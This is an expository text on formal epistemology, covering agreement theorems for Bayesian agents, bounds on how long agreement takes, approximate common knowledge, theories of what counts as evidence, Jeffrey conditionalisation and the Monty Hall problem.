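Agents who don't have common knowledge of their credences can get it by announcing them. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if two agents with a common prior take turns to announce their credences, and there are finitely many states, they stop changing their minds after a finite number of announcements and are then in agreement. The nine-state example takes four announcements:

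| Announcement | States it rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ana: 1/3 | 4, where she would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Ana's first announcement gives Ben no new information about the state, since he had already ruled out 7, 8 and 9. Ben's reply gives her none either. But the two announcements make it common knowledge that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If it were 4, Ana would now be certain of H. When she announces 1/3 again, Ben learns that the state isn't 4 and lowers his credence in H to 1/3.

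Announcements help only if each agent can work out what the other's credence reveals. Aumann illustrates this with two people who know nothing about a coin's chance of heads and so start with a uniform prior over it. Each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and has credence 2/3 that the next toss will land heads, and the other sees tails and has credence 1/3. If they know that each made one toss, they can infer each other's result from the announced credences, and both move to 1/2. But someone who made four tosses and saw three heads would also announce 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may give more weight to their own tosses, and they may need several more rounds of announcements before their credences are equal.

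The announcements that lead to agreement can look very odd from outside. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, show that almost any finite series of announcements could come from two perfect reasoners with a common prior. The one restriction is that if either announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. Two agents might both say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4. Or each might repeat a different number for a hundred rounds before one suddenly adopts the other's. A transcript that stops before the end therefore can't prove that either agent was irrational.

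### When agents agree but have not pooled their evidence

Agents can agree without learning what their combined evidence shows. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Ana sees only the first, Ben sees only the second, and H is the proposition that they match. Ana and Ben each have credence 1/2 in H, whatever they see. Their credences are common knowledge from the start, and they are equal, as the theorem requires. Ana and Ben would learn nothing by announcing them, because each would say 1/2 whichever way their coin had landed. But if they told each other what they had seen, both would know whether H is true.

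The trouble arises because the two coins are evidence about H only in combination. Agreement reflects the combined evidence much better when each agent's evidence bears on the question separately. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, consider a group whose members want to know which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. Each member receives a private signal, and the signals are independent of each other given the true hypothesis. If the group reaches agreement on a credence, by whatever form of communication, it is exactly the credence they would have had if everyone had seen every signal. Private tosses of a coin that may be biased are signals of this kind, which is why Ana and Ben could earlier get all the relevant information from six tosses by announcing two numbers.

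Under weaker conditions, there is less of a guarantee that the group will learn the truth. If the members' initial credences are merely uncorrelated given the true hypothesis, Mossel and colleagues show that the chance of the group settling on the wrong hypothesis falls at least in inverse proportion to its size. If the signals depend on each other in other ways, even a very large group may agree without learning the truth. A group may also fail if its members learn only which hypothesis each of them would bet on, and not how confident they are. In the known examples of such failure, the opinions of a few members usually dominate everyone else's.

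### How many messages agreement takes

The 1982 result guarantees that the conversation will end, but not that it will end soon. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, suspected that it might take absurdly long, and that this might explain why honest and rational people disagree. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved his own guess wrong. Suppose two agents with a common prior take turns to announce their credences, and want to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. They will reach that point after at most

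> 1/(δε²)

messages, however many states there are and however much each agent knows. To be within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 messages. Aaronson remarks that the world would be a remarkably different place if an hour's conversation could bring any two people that close on a question like the effect of global warming on sea levels.

The proof depends on how an announcement changes the listener's credence. Suppose Ben says there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Ana replies that she thinks the chance is 90 per cent. She should then expect him to move to 90 per cent on average, not just to 10 or 15 per cent out of politeness. He now has her conclusion as well as his own evidence, and if she expected his evidence to bring his credence below 90 per cent on average, her own should already be lower.

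Let *a* be the credence that Ana announces and *b* Ben's credence after he hears it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Among all the states in which Ana would announce a given number, Ben's new credences average out to that number.
2. It follows that the average of *b*² over all the states, weighted by the prior, is greater than the average of *a*² by exactly the average of (*b* − *a*)².
3. If there is still a probability of at least δ that *a* and *b* differ by more than ε, the average of (*b* − *a*)² is more than δε².
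4. The same holds when Ben replies and Ana updates. Every message therefore raises the average square of the listener's credence to more than δε² above the speaker's, for as long as the disagreement lasts.
5. A credence is never greater than 1, so its average square can't exceed 1 either. The disagreement can't survive more than 1/(δε²) messages.

In the nine-state example, the average square of Ana's credence is 2/27 before she speaks. After her announcement, the average square of Ben's credence is 3/27. After Ben's announcement, the average for Ana is 4/27, and it stays at 4/27 when Ben updates for the last time, because by then they agree in every state.

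Aaronson (2004) explains intuitively why the bound has this form in *The Communication Cost of Agreement*. An eavesdropper who had the same prior as Ana and Ben but heard only their announcements would learn something from each one. As long as Ana and Ben disagree by about ε, each announcement moves the eavesdropper's credence by about ε in an unpredictable direction. The credence therefore follows a random walk between 0 and 1, which usually reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps. By then the eavesdropper is nearly certain of the answer, so Ana and Ben are probably close to agreement.

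Aaronson shows that two bits per message are enough, even though a credence could have endless decimal places. Each agent reports only whether their credence is well above the eavesdropper's, well below it, or near it. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), though his proof has a much larger constant, 3,072, which he didn't try to reduce. He also constructs cases in which announcing full credences takes almost 1/ε² messages, while a different method, which adds random noise to what the agents reveal, takes only two.

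The bound doesn't cover exact agreement, which in the worst case requires the agents to exchange everything they know. The probability of 1 − δ also comes from the agents' own prior, so the result shows only that they expect to agree soon. If the actual state is one they both thought extremely unlikely, the conversation may take much longer. The bound also leaves out the computation needed to produce the messages, which can be enormous.

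### When common knowledge is only approximate

People rarely have common knowledge in the strict sense. A listener may have misheard or may doubt that the speaker was serious, and even a small doubt at any level means that common knowledge is missing. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that the theorem fails only gradually when knowledge is replaced with a high credence, so it is still relevant to real conversations.

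Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, sets out their definitions. An agent *p-believes* an event if the agent's credence in it is at least *p*. An event is *evident p-belief* if every agent p-believes it whenever it happens. An event *C* is *common p-belief* in a given state if the state belongs to some evident p-belief event *E*, and everyone p-believes *C* whenever *E* happens. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, give an equivalent definition by replacing "knows" with "p-believes" in the usual layered definition of common knowledge.

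In the nine-state example, before anyone speaks, Ana is certain of the event {1, 2, 3} whenever it happens. Ben then knows only that the state is one of the first four, so he gives the event a credence of 3/4. The event is therefore evident to degree 3/4. When it happens, both agents are also certain that Ana's credence in the proposition in question is 1/3 and Ben's is 1/2, so these credences are common 3/4-belief.

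Monderer and Samet proved that if agents have a common prior and their posteriors are common *p*-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − *p*), which is 0.10 when *p* is 0.95. Neeman halved the bound to 1 − *p*, or 0.05 for the same *p*. Ana's 1/3 and Ben's 1/2 are within Neeman's bound, since they differ by 1/6 and the bound is 1/4 when *p* is 3/4.

Neeman's proof follows the same lines as Aumann's, but it uses a separate event for each agent, made up of that agent's cells, instead of one evident event made up of whole cells for both. Given Ana's event, the probability of Ben's is at least *p*, and vice versa. Let *x* be the prior probability of H given that both events happen. Ana's credence is an average in which *x* has a weight of at least *p*, so it lies between *px* and *px* + (1 − *p*). Ben's lies in the same range, so their credences differ by at most 1 − *p*.

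No better bound is possible. For a *p* of 0.95, Neeman's example has three states with probabilities 1/21, 19/21 and 1/21. Ana can tell only whether the state is the third, and Ben can tell only whether it is the first. H is true in the first two states. If the state is the second, Ana is certain of H, while Ben's credence in H is 19/20. Each gives the second state a credence of 19/20, so their credences in H are common 0.95-belief, and these credences differ by exactly 0.05.

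Later papers extend this result. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) covers a more general way of representing degrees of belief. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) defines approximate common knowledge in a way that also works when there are too many states to list. This definition allows two small errors: an event may differ slightly from anything the agents can discern, and part of it may lie outside what they are supposed to know. How far apart the agents' credences can be then depends only on the size of these errors and on how precisely the agents know each other's credences. The paper's results also cover agents who learn of each other's opinions through a noisy channel.

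### Whether human disagreement is honest

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson conclude from results like these that most human disagreement is not honest. People often keep disagreeing after telling each other that they disagree, which honest and rational truth-seekers with a common prior wouldn't do. Cowen and Hanson mainly accuse people of deceiving themselves, not of lying. They think people favour their own judgement in a way that they would criticise in anyone else.

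One reply is that people don't have a common prior. Aaronson points out that people with a common prior would assign the same probabilities to every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. Someone who says "we just weigh the evidence differently" is therefore denying that there is a common prior.

Cowen and Hanson respond by asking where the difference in priors came from. If it came from a teacher or a choice of career, they argue, the two people had the same prior before that influence, so what looks like a difference in priors is really a difference in experience. Tracing the difference back as far as possible leaves only differences in genes, and Hanson argues, as he did with the two astronomers, that these give nobody a reason to favour their own prior.

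The step about teachers and careers has a gap, because a teacher may change how a student weighs evidence without giving them anything to conditionalise on. The student's later opinions then don't come from the old prior plus new evidence, and going back to a time before the teacher doesn't restore a common starting point. The student may have reason to worry about this, but it isn't dishonest to have been taught by one person rather than another.

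Another reply is that people lack common knowledge, which Dai writes is a much stricter requirement than it sounds. The obvious way for two people to meet it is to tell each other all their evidence, but then no theorem is needed to show that they will agree. Exchanging credences achieves much the same thing through long chains of inference, which a single mistake can ruin. Dai concludes that two honest people with a common prior may keep disagreeing because finishing the exchange would take too much effort. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard for people's honest estimates to become common knowledge.

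Approximate results make this reply less convincing. If two people with a common prior have credences of 0.3 and 0.7, Neeman's bound implies that these can't be common p-belief for any *p* above 0.6. People who have argued openly for an hour usually seem much surer than that of where the other stands. Aaronson's reasoning also implies that, under their common prior, the chance that a gap of 0.4 or more survives 100 honest announcements is at most 1/(100 × 0.4²), or about 6 per cent. The long stalemates that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe are possible, but the people in them must have thought them unlikely beforehand.

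Both calculations assume that each person draws every available inference from what the other says and trusts the other to do the same. People can't do this, and failing to do it isn't dishonest. The theorem therefore shows that people who knowingly disagree must lack something, but not necessarily honesty. They may instead lack a common prior, the ability to reason perfectly, or confidence that the other person has that ability.

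Aumann wrote that his theorem might count as evidence against the view that everyone has the same prior, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. He didn't think the evidence conclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic biases, such as ignoring information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already believe. Someone who suspects a friend of such a bias can share the friend's prior and know the friend's opinion, but still have an honest reason not to adopt it.

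## What makes a proposition evident enough to conditionalise on

After watching three tosses, Ana and Ben each became certain that the coin had landed heads three times. In the theorems about merging and agreement, agents also become certain of whatever they learn. But people misread screens, misremember dates and trust unreliable witnesses, so a theory of evidence has to explain which propositions a reasoner may treat as certain.

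### Certainties that later evidence can't undo

Once an agent has conditionalised on a proposition, their credence in it stays at 1 whatever they conditionalise on next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* lists this property as the "preservation of certainties".

Suppose Ana walks into a room where a wall looks red. Beforehand, she thought the wall equally likely to be red or white. She also gave a credence of 0.1, whatever the wall's colour, to the room having red lamps, which would make a white wall look red. What she should believe now depends on what her evidence is:

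> If her evidence is "the wall looks red": credence that it is red = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91
>
> If her evidence is "the wall is red": credence that it is red = 1

Ana then learns from the caretaker that the lamps are red. If she conditionalised on how the wall looked, her credence goes back to 0.5, because either wall would look red in that light. If she conditionalised on the wall being red, her credence stays at 1. If the caretaker then changes the lamps and the wall turns out to be white, she can't use the formula to update, because she would have to divide by 0.

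An agent with credence 1 in a proposition should bet on it at any odds. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2023) writes that he knows what he had for breakfast but wouldn't take a bet on it at a billion to one.

An agent can avoid such mistakes by accepting as evidence only propositions that it will never have to give up. Alternatively, it can allow for the loss of evidence by keeping one initial prior and conditionalising that prior, at each moment, on its total evidence at that moment, instead of updating its latest credences. If "the wall is red" drops out of Ana's evidence when she hears about the lamps, her remaining evidence is how the wall looks and what she has learned about the lamps, and her credence that the wall is red falls from 1 to 0.5. Williamson's theory works this way, and Dunn's *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence* (2010) also modifies conditionalisation so that agents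 can lose evidence. But a theory that allows this has to explain when a proposition stops being evidence as well as when it becomes evidence.

### Proposed conditions and four cases

Philosophers have proposed several conditions for a proposition to be part of a person's evidence. The main ones are that the proposition is true, that the person is certain of it, that they know it, that they are justified in believing it without inferring it from anything else, and that they can tell by reflection alone that it is part of their evidence.

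The American philosophers C. I. Lewis and Roderick Chisholm thought that propositions about a person's present experiences and thoughts could meet all of these conditions. They held that nothing else is directly evident, apart from truths of reason such as those of logic. Williamson requires only knowledge, which implies truth. Alvin Goldman requires only justification without inference. Juan Comesaña ties evidence to what experience justifies a person in believing, and allows evidence to be false. Dunn explains evidence entirely in terms of reliability. Weatherson counts as evidence what a person knows without needing further support, and thinks that this depends on the question the person is trying to answer.

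Four cases show the differences. In the first, Ana sees a red wall lit by ordinary lamps, but she doesn't know what the lighting is. In the second, she remembers that the library closes at six on Fridays, but not how she learned this. In the third, a reliable colleague correctly tells her that the last train isn't running tonight. In the fourth, a machine gives Ana's twin exactly the same experiences and apparent memories as Ana, but there is no wall in front of the twin, the twin's library closes at eight, and the twin's last train is running.

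| What evidence consists of | The wall | The library | The train | Does the twin have the same evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present experiences and thoughts (Lewis, Chisholm) | It looks red | Ana seems to remember that it closes at six | Ana seems to hear someone say that it isn't running | Yes |
| What the person knows (Williamson) | It is red, if the lamps couldn't easily have misled her | It closes at six | It isn't running | No |
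| What experience justifies, true or false (Comesaña) | It is red, if she has no reason to suspect the lamps | It closes at six, if apparent memories justify as experiences do | It isn't running, if hearing a report justifies believing it directly | Yes |
| What the person is justified in believing without inference (Goldman) | As for Comesaña | As for Comesaña | As for Comesaña | Yes, if the twin's beliefs are equally justified |
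| Knowledge that needs no further support in the current inquiry (Weatherson) | It is red, unless the lighting is in question | It closes at six, unless her memory is in question | It isn't running, unless the colleague's reliability is in question | No |

### Reports of present experience

Lewis argued in the 1940s that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Suppose it is probable for Ana that the wall is red because it looks red to her. If it were only probable that the wall looked red to her, something else would have to make that probable, and so on without end. Lewis thought this regress had to stop at something Ana couldn't be wrong about, and that she can't be wrong about how things appear to her. Chisholm called such states *self-presenting*. If Ana is in one and considers whether she is, it is evident to her that she is.

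This view explains why the deceived twin seems just as reasonable as Ana. They have the same evidence, so if they start from the same prior they should end with the same credences. The view also makes the irreversibility of conditionalising mostly harmless, because Ana will never have to take back that the wall looked red to her at noon.

People can be wrong about their own experiences. When Ana looks at a hen with 48 speckles, her experience may contain 48 speckles, though she can't tell it from an experience of 47. If the experience alone makes it evident that there are 48, she has to conditionalise on a proposition she can't recognise as true. If only her judgements about the experience make propositions evident, she may conditionalise on a false one, because those judgements can be mistaken.

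Weatherson makes a similar point with a game in which a player chooses one of two sentences, states whether it is true, and wins $50 for being right. Parveen has just noticed her friend Rahul across a restaurant where it is hard to see people clearly. Her sentences are "two plus two equals four" and "Rahul is in this restaurant". She should obviously choose the arithmetic. But if Rahul's presence is part of her evidence, both sentences have probability 1 and it shouldn't matter which she chooses. Weatherson argues that limiting her evidence to the fact that she seems to see Rahul doesn't solve the problem, because the arithmetic is still a better choice than a sentence about how things seem to her.

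The view also makes agreement depend heavily on priors. If all evidence is about appearances, Ana can't learn from evidence alone that walls that look red are usually red, because she never has evidence about walls to compare with how they look. The connection has to come from her prior. An equally coherent agent whose prior strongly favoured the machine could have all of Ana's experiences and still be convinced that there are no walls.

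### Evidence as knowledge

Williamson holds that a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows (E = K). In one of his arguments, balls are drawn from a bag and put back after each draw. Someone has watched the first several draws on film, and all of them were red. They have a justified true belief that the next draw, which they haven't yet watched, was red too, but they don't know it. Their evidence seems consistent with the next draw having been black, but it isn't consistent with the first draw having been black. So justified true belief isn't enough to make a proposition part of someone's evidence, and Williamson thinks the person must know it.

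On this theory, Ana's evidence can include facts about the library and the train without her having to reconstruct them from her present experiences. But surroundings she can't see may affect what her evidence is. If the caretaker puts in red lamps every other day, Ana probably doesn't know that the wall is red, even on a day with ordinary lamps. Her evidence then includes only how the wall looks, and after the same glance her credence that it is red is 0.91 or lower instead of 1.

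The twin doesn't know that there is a red wall, because there isn't one. Ana and the twin could therefore start from the same prior, have the same experiences and conditionalise correctly, yet end with different credences. Uniqueness permits this, since their evidence differs. Critics find it hard to accept that Ana should be certain and the twin should not, when neither could notice the difference. Williamson replies that a twin who is certain of the wall has an excellent excuse but isn't justified. The critics rely on the idea that a rational person can tell what their evidence is, which Williamson rejects.

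Goldman objected that E = K lets people draw conclusions from their own conclusions. Weatherson develops the objection with an example like this one. Suppose you have checked what the pigeons eat everywhere within three miles. Diets vary slowly from place to place, so you can infer, and come to know, that the pattern holds for another mile. The data don't support a conclusion about the mile after that. But if everything you know is evidence, your conclusion about the fourth mile is now evidence, so you can reason as though you had checked four miles and infer that the pattern holds for a fifth.

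An agent who adds each conclusion to its evidence before drawing the next would become overconfident. Suppose the pattern has a 95 per cent chance of continuing through each further mile, given that it has held so far. Its chance of continuing for 20 miles is then 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, but the agent would end up certain of all 20. Williamson could reply that each step adds some risk of error, so at some point the agent stops gaining knowledge. But he would then need to explain why a fourth mile that the agent only inferred supports less than one it checked, when both are part of its evidence.

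Weatherson also describes a problem about losing evidence. Ankita learns that Tweety is a flying bird. Bojan learns only that Tweety is a bird and infers, correctly, that Tweety flies. Both know that Tweety flies. The next day they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Ankita still knows that Tweety flies, but Bojan no longer does. This is easy to explain if Bojan's evidence was only ever that Tweety was a bird. If his evidence also included that Tweety flies, we need to explain why he lost it when Ankita didn't. Weatherson counts this as a difficulty for E = K but not a refutation, because any theory that allows evidence to be lost must explain how.

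### Justified beliefs, true or false

Goldman's condition avoids the problem about pigeons, because the belief about the fourth mile depends on inference and so isn't evidence. It also handles Williamson's bag of balls, where the belief about the next draw is justified, but only by inference from the earlier draws.

Neither Goldman nor Comesaña requires evidence to be true. This is appealing partly because it makes sense of how mistaken people act. Someone who puts a glass marble in their mouth because it looks exactly like a sweet may be acting rationally, and it is natural to describe their reason as "this is a sweet", not "this looks like a sweet". Similarly, Comesaña can give the same explanation for why Ana and her twin each reach out to touch a red wall. He agrees with Lewis that they have the same evidence, but thinks it is about walls, not appearances.

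A problem arises when the twin conditionalises on the false proposition "There is a red wall here", because the twin then gives it credence 1 and the truth credence 0. Sturgeon's *When Epistemic Models Misfire* raises the general problem with a case in which there appears to be a dog in front of you. If "there is a dog" is part of your evidence, and your credence in any proposition should match its probability on your total evidence, then you must be exactly as confident that there is a dog as that everything is identical to itself. Yet there may well be no dog, while there is no risk that the claim about identity is false. Williamson faces a version of this problem too, but on his theory an agent can at least never become certain of a falsehood by conditionalising on its evidence. Comesaña needs agents to be able to lose evidence, since otherwise the twin could never discover the machine.

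Memory raises another problem, which Weatherson takes from Alexander Bird, for any view that excludes beliefs from evidence because they came from inference. Suppose Ana once saw a notice about staffing, inferred that the library closes at six on Fridays, and then forgot the notice. She now learns that it is Friday and concludes that the library will close at six today. Her conclusion seems rational, but it is hard to say what evidence supports it. If beliefs that began as inferences never count as evidence, the closing time can't be part of her evidence. If the forgotten notice is still her evidence, she should also be able to draw new conclusions about what it said, which she can't.

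Weatherson concludes that evidence is *basic* knowledge, by which he means knowledge that needs no further support now, however the person first acquired it. Oddly, this means that forgetting a source can let someone keep evidence they would otherwise lose. Jaidyn learns something from a reliable historian's book and later forgets where he read it. A friend who has confused this historian with someone else then persuades him not to trust the historian. According to Weatherson, Jaidyn still knows what he read, and it is part of his evidence, but he would have lost it if he had remembered the source. An idealised agent with perfect memory would remember the source, so in this respect it could have less evidence than a forgetful person.

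### What a person may take as given in an inquiry

Weatherson thinks the question a person is trying to answer also affects what counts as their evidence. What a good history book reports can be evidence while you are thinking about the period, but not while you are wondering whether the book is reliable. Similarly, Parveen's evidence would normally include Rahul's presence, but it doesn't while she is choosing between the two sentences.

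Weatherson proposes a way to work out when this happens. Suppose Ana can bet on a proposition *p* that may or may not be part of her evidence, and the rest of her evidence gives *p* a probability of 0.9. She wins 1 unit if *p* is true and loses L units if it is false. The bet is worth 1 if *p* is part of her evidence and 0.9 − 0.1L if it isn't. His simplest suggestion is to average the two values and count *p* as evidence only if the average is at least the value of the alternative, which here is 0 for declining the bet.

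| Possible loss | Value if *p* is evidence | Value if it isn't | Average | Is *p* evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | yes |
| 100 | 1 | −9.1 | −4.05 | no |

Weatherson admits that averaging looks arbitrary, but he supports it with an argument from game theory. In the game, an ideal interpreter decides what Ana's evidence is and wants her actions to make sense given that evidence. Ana wants to do whatever her evidence makes rational. They coordinate if she takes the bet and *p* is part of her evidence, or if she declines it and *p* isn't. He argues that because people never know exactly what their evidence is, rational players will settle on the less risky of these outcomes. In cases like Ana's, that gives the same answer as averaging.

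This explains why ordinary knowledge can support ordinary decisions without justifying reckless ones. But the cut-off also makes credences depend on the stakes, which is strange. By the averaging rule, *p* stops being evidence when the possible loss rises above 19. So if someone offers Ana a bet with a loss of 20 instead of 19, her credence in *p* should drop from 1 to 0.9, though she has learned nothing that bears on whether *p* is true. Two ideal agents with the same prior and the same history could also have different credences just because they face different decisions. To know whether two agents share their evidence, we would have to know what each is deciding.

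### Updating without certainty

All these theories assume that when a person learns something, some proposition should become certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected this assumption. In *Decision*, he describes walking down Broadway with his wife and gradually realising that they were looking at David Dinkins, the mayor of New York. They noticed police and cameramen, they knew an election was coming, and a man came over and shook their hands. By the end they had no doubt that it was the mayor. But they couldn't have listed the sensations that convinced them, because people sense far more than they can describe. The propositions they could have stated, such as that the people in uniform were police, were uncertain, since the people they saw might all have been actors.

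Jeffrey's rule lets experience change credences over a set of alternatives without making any of them certain. Suppose that exactly one of the alternatives D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ is true, and that experience gives each a new credence. For any other proposition H,

> new Cr(H) = Cr(H | D₁) × new Cr(D₁) + … + Cr(H | Dₙ) × new Cr(Dₙ).

This is *Jeffrey conditionalisation*. In his best-known example, an agent looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems to be green, but it might be blue or even violet. The agent also cares whether the cloth will sell tomorrow, and its colour affects the chance of that:

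| Colour | Credence before | Credence after | Chance of selling if it is this colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

> Before: 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.56
>
> After: 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42

Ordinary conditionalising is the special case in which one alternative gets probability 1. Since no colour has gone to probability 0, the agent can change its mind again when it sees the cloth in daylight.

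Jeffrey's rule also suggests an answer to Lewis. The agent's credence of 0.70 in green can be the direct effect of looking at the cloth and doesn't have to come from some other proposition that makes green probable, so the regress never starts. If identical experiences have identical effects, Ana and her twin will change their credences in the same way, though there is no proposition that both have learned.

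The rule requires *rigidity*, which means that the experience doesn't change the agent's credence in H given any one of the alternatives. Ordinary conditionalising requires this too. *Probability*, another chapter by Jeffrey, gives the example of a bag of jelly beans in which half the green ones taste of lime and half of mint. You take one out and see that it is green. Conditionalising on "it is green" gives you a credence of 1/2 in mint. But if you also noticed the shade, and you know that beans of that shade are twice as likely to be mint as lime, your credence should be 2/3, even though "it is green" is certain and true. Jeffrey points out in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that conditionalising on a proposition is right only if you fully believe it and its bearing on every other proposition stays the same. A proposition can therefore be completely evident and still be the wrong one to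 conditionalise on, because it leaves out something else you learned.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, object that Jeffrey's rule doesn't always minimise expected inaccuracy. They think that an agent whose experience fixes new credences for the colours should choose, from the sets of credences that fit these, the one with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated with its old credences. If inaccuracy is squared distance from the truth, the agent must raise or lower its credence in every possibility within a colour by the same amount, except that no credence can fall below 0. In the cloth example, this makes the agent's credence in a sale 0.465, instead of the 0.42 that Jeffrey's rule gives. It also makes the agent certain that the cloth will sell if it is violet, because its credence that the cloth is violet and won't sell drops to 0.

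It is hard to see how a glance by candlelight could justify that certainty, which seems a reason to doubt the norm when it is applied without further constraints. Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept that Jeffrey's rule follows if rigidity is added as a constraint. An agent who knows that the candlelight reveals nothing about what customers want has good reason to add rigidity.

### Which inputs are right

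A more serious objection is that Jeffrey's rule takes the new credences for the alternatives as given. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same prior and look at the same cloth by the same candle. Ana's credence in green goes to 0.70 and Ben's goes to 0.99. If both then apply the rule correctly, it doesn't imply that either has made a mistake. Ordinary conditionalising guarantees that agents with the same prior and the same total evidence reach the same posterior, but Jeffrey's rule allows agents with the same prior and the same experience to reach different ones.

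Some of Jeffrey's followers accept this. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes a view on which learning has no ideal, unbiased starting point, and a change of belief can be justified even if the agent learns nothing for certain. A defender of Uniqueness, by contrast, would want a theory of which credences an experience justifies, and that theory would have to do what a theory of evidence does.

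In the published edition of *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) doubts that experience ever teaches someone the exact probability of one proposition without also teaching them some other proposition for certain, and writes that he has never had such an experience. He also argues that people have to rule things out to make decisions. Someone planning a Super Bowl party might list the 32 teams that could win. If they may never rule anything out, they also need to consider the possibility that none of the 32 wins. That could happen because the league cancels the game, which would ruin the party, or because a new team joins and wins, which might make it a triumph. There is no sensible way to say how likely each of these is, so there is no sensible value to give the party if none of the 32 wins.

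Jeffrey's defenders can reply that the numbers in the rule are idealisations, as precise credences are throughout Bayesian theory. They can also say that leaving a possibility off a list when planning a party is different from permanently giving it credence 0. But planners still need some account of which possibilities they can reasonably leave off, which is close to the original question about evidence.

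Another objection is that the order of experiences can matter. Suppose Ana's credence that a wall is red starts at 0.5. A glance by lamplight takes it to 0.8, and a later glance at dusk takes it to 0.6. If each glance fixes her new credence, she ends at 0.6, but would have ended at 0.8 if the glances had come in the reverse order. An agent who conditionalises on two propositions ends with the same credences in either order.

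The usual reply is that 0.8 reflects Ana's starting credence as well as what the lamplight showed. As *Probability* explains, new odds are old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The lamplight moved Ana's odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4, and the dusk moved them from 4:1 to 1.5:1, a factor of 0.375. If dusk had come first with the same factor, her credence would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.27, and the lamplight would then have raised it to 0.6. If we describe experiences by these factors, their order makes no difference, because the factors are multiplied together.

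Two agents with different priors can also share these factors. Jeffrey (2012), in *Probability Dynamics; Collaboration*, applies his method to learning from other people's experience. Suppose Ben hasn't seen the cloth and thinks it is probably violet. If he adopts Ana's credence of 0.70 in green, he takes on her prior as well as what she saw. Instead, he can multiply each of his own credences by the factor by which hers changed, and then rescale them so that they sum to 1:

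| Colour | Ana before | Ana after | Factor | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Ana and Ben still disagree about the colour, but now only because their priors differed. Ben has used Ana's glance without either of them having to state a proposition she learned from it.

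This solves the problem of order but doesn't fully solve the problem of inputs. If a glance by lamplight always multiplies the odds by 4, Ana can take her credence from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98 by looking at the same wall in the same light three times. The second glance should hardly move her, because she has already taken account of what it shows. Daniel Garber raised this problem in 1980 for a rule proposed by Hartry Field, which takes such factors as inputs. Similarly, if Ben had looked at the cloth by the same candle, multiplying by Ana's factors as well as his own could count much the same evidence twice. So the right factor depends on what the agent has already learned, and the rule doesn't determine it.

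Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, suggests how an ideal agent might get its inputs. Imagine an agent with a temperature sensor that is good but not perfect. Schwarz gives the agent's credences an extra dimension of "imaginary" propositions and links each state of the sensor to one of them. When the sensor enters a state, the agent becomes certain of the matching imaginary proposition, and its new credences about the temperature follow by ordinary conditionalising. Suppose the agent starts at 0.5 that the room is warm, and gives the imaginary proposition a credence of 0.9 if the room is warm and 0.3 if it is cold. It ends with

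> (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

The agent isn't certain of anything about the temperature, but its credence of 0.75 is no longer arbitrary, because it comes from the credences in its prior that link temperatures to imaginary propositions. Two agents could therefore agree about every real possibility, have identical sensors in identical states, and still reach different credences about the temperature because their priors link it to the imaginary propositions differently. To be sure of agreeing, they would need a common prior over the imaginary propositions as well as the real ones.

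## Updating when evidence does not reveal what it is

On any view of what evidence is, an agent might learn E without learning that E is its total evidence. It could then conditionalise either on E or on the proposition that E is what it has learned. The Monty Hall problem shows how much the results can differ.

### The Monty Hall problem

A prize is behind one of three doors, and Ana thinks each door equally likely. She picks door 2. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens one of the other doors and shows her that it is empty. If doors 1 and 3 are both empty, he tosses a coin to decide which to open. Suppose he opens door 1.

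Ana has learned that the prize isn't behind door 1. If she conditionalises on that alone, doors 2 and 3 each get a credence of 1/2. But she gets a different answer if she conditionalises on the fact that the host showed her door 1:

> Cr(door 2 | the host shows door 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

The credence that the prize is behind door 3 is then 2/3, because the host had to open door 1 if the prize was behind door 3, but had only a 1/2 chance of opening it if the prize was behind door 2.

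Real contestants see which door the host opened, so their evidence includes that fact, and ordinary conditionalising gives them the right answer. *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) uses a version with cups to ask about an agent whose total evidence is only that one particular place is empty. If Ana were such an agent, her credence in door 2 would rise to 1/2 whichever door the host opened, and she could work this out beforehand.

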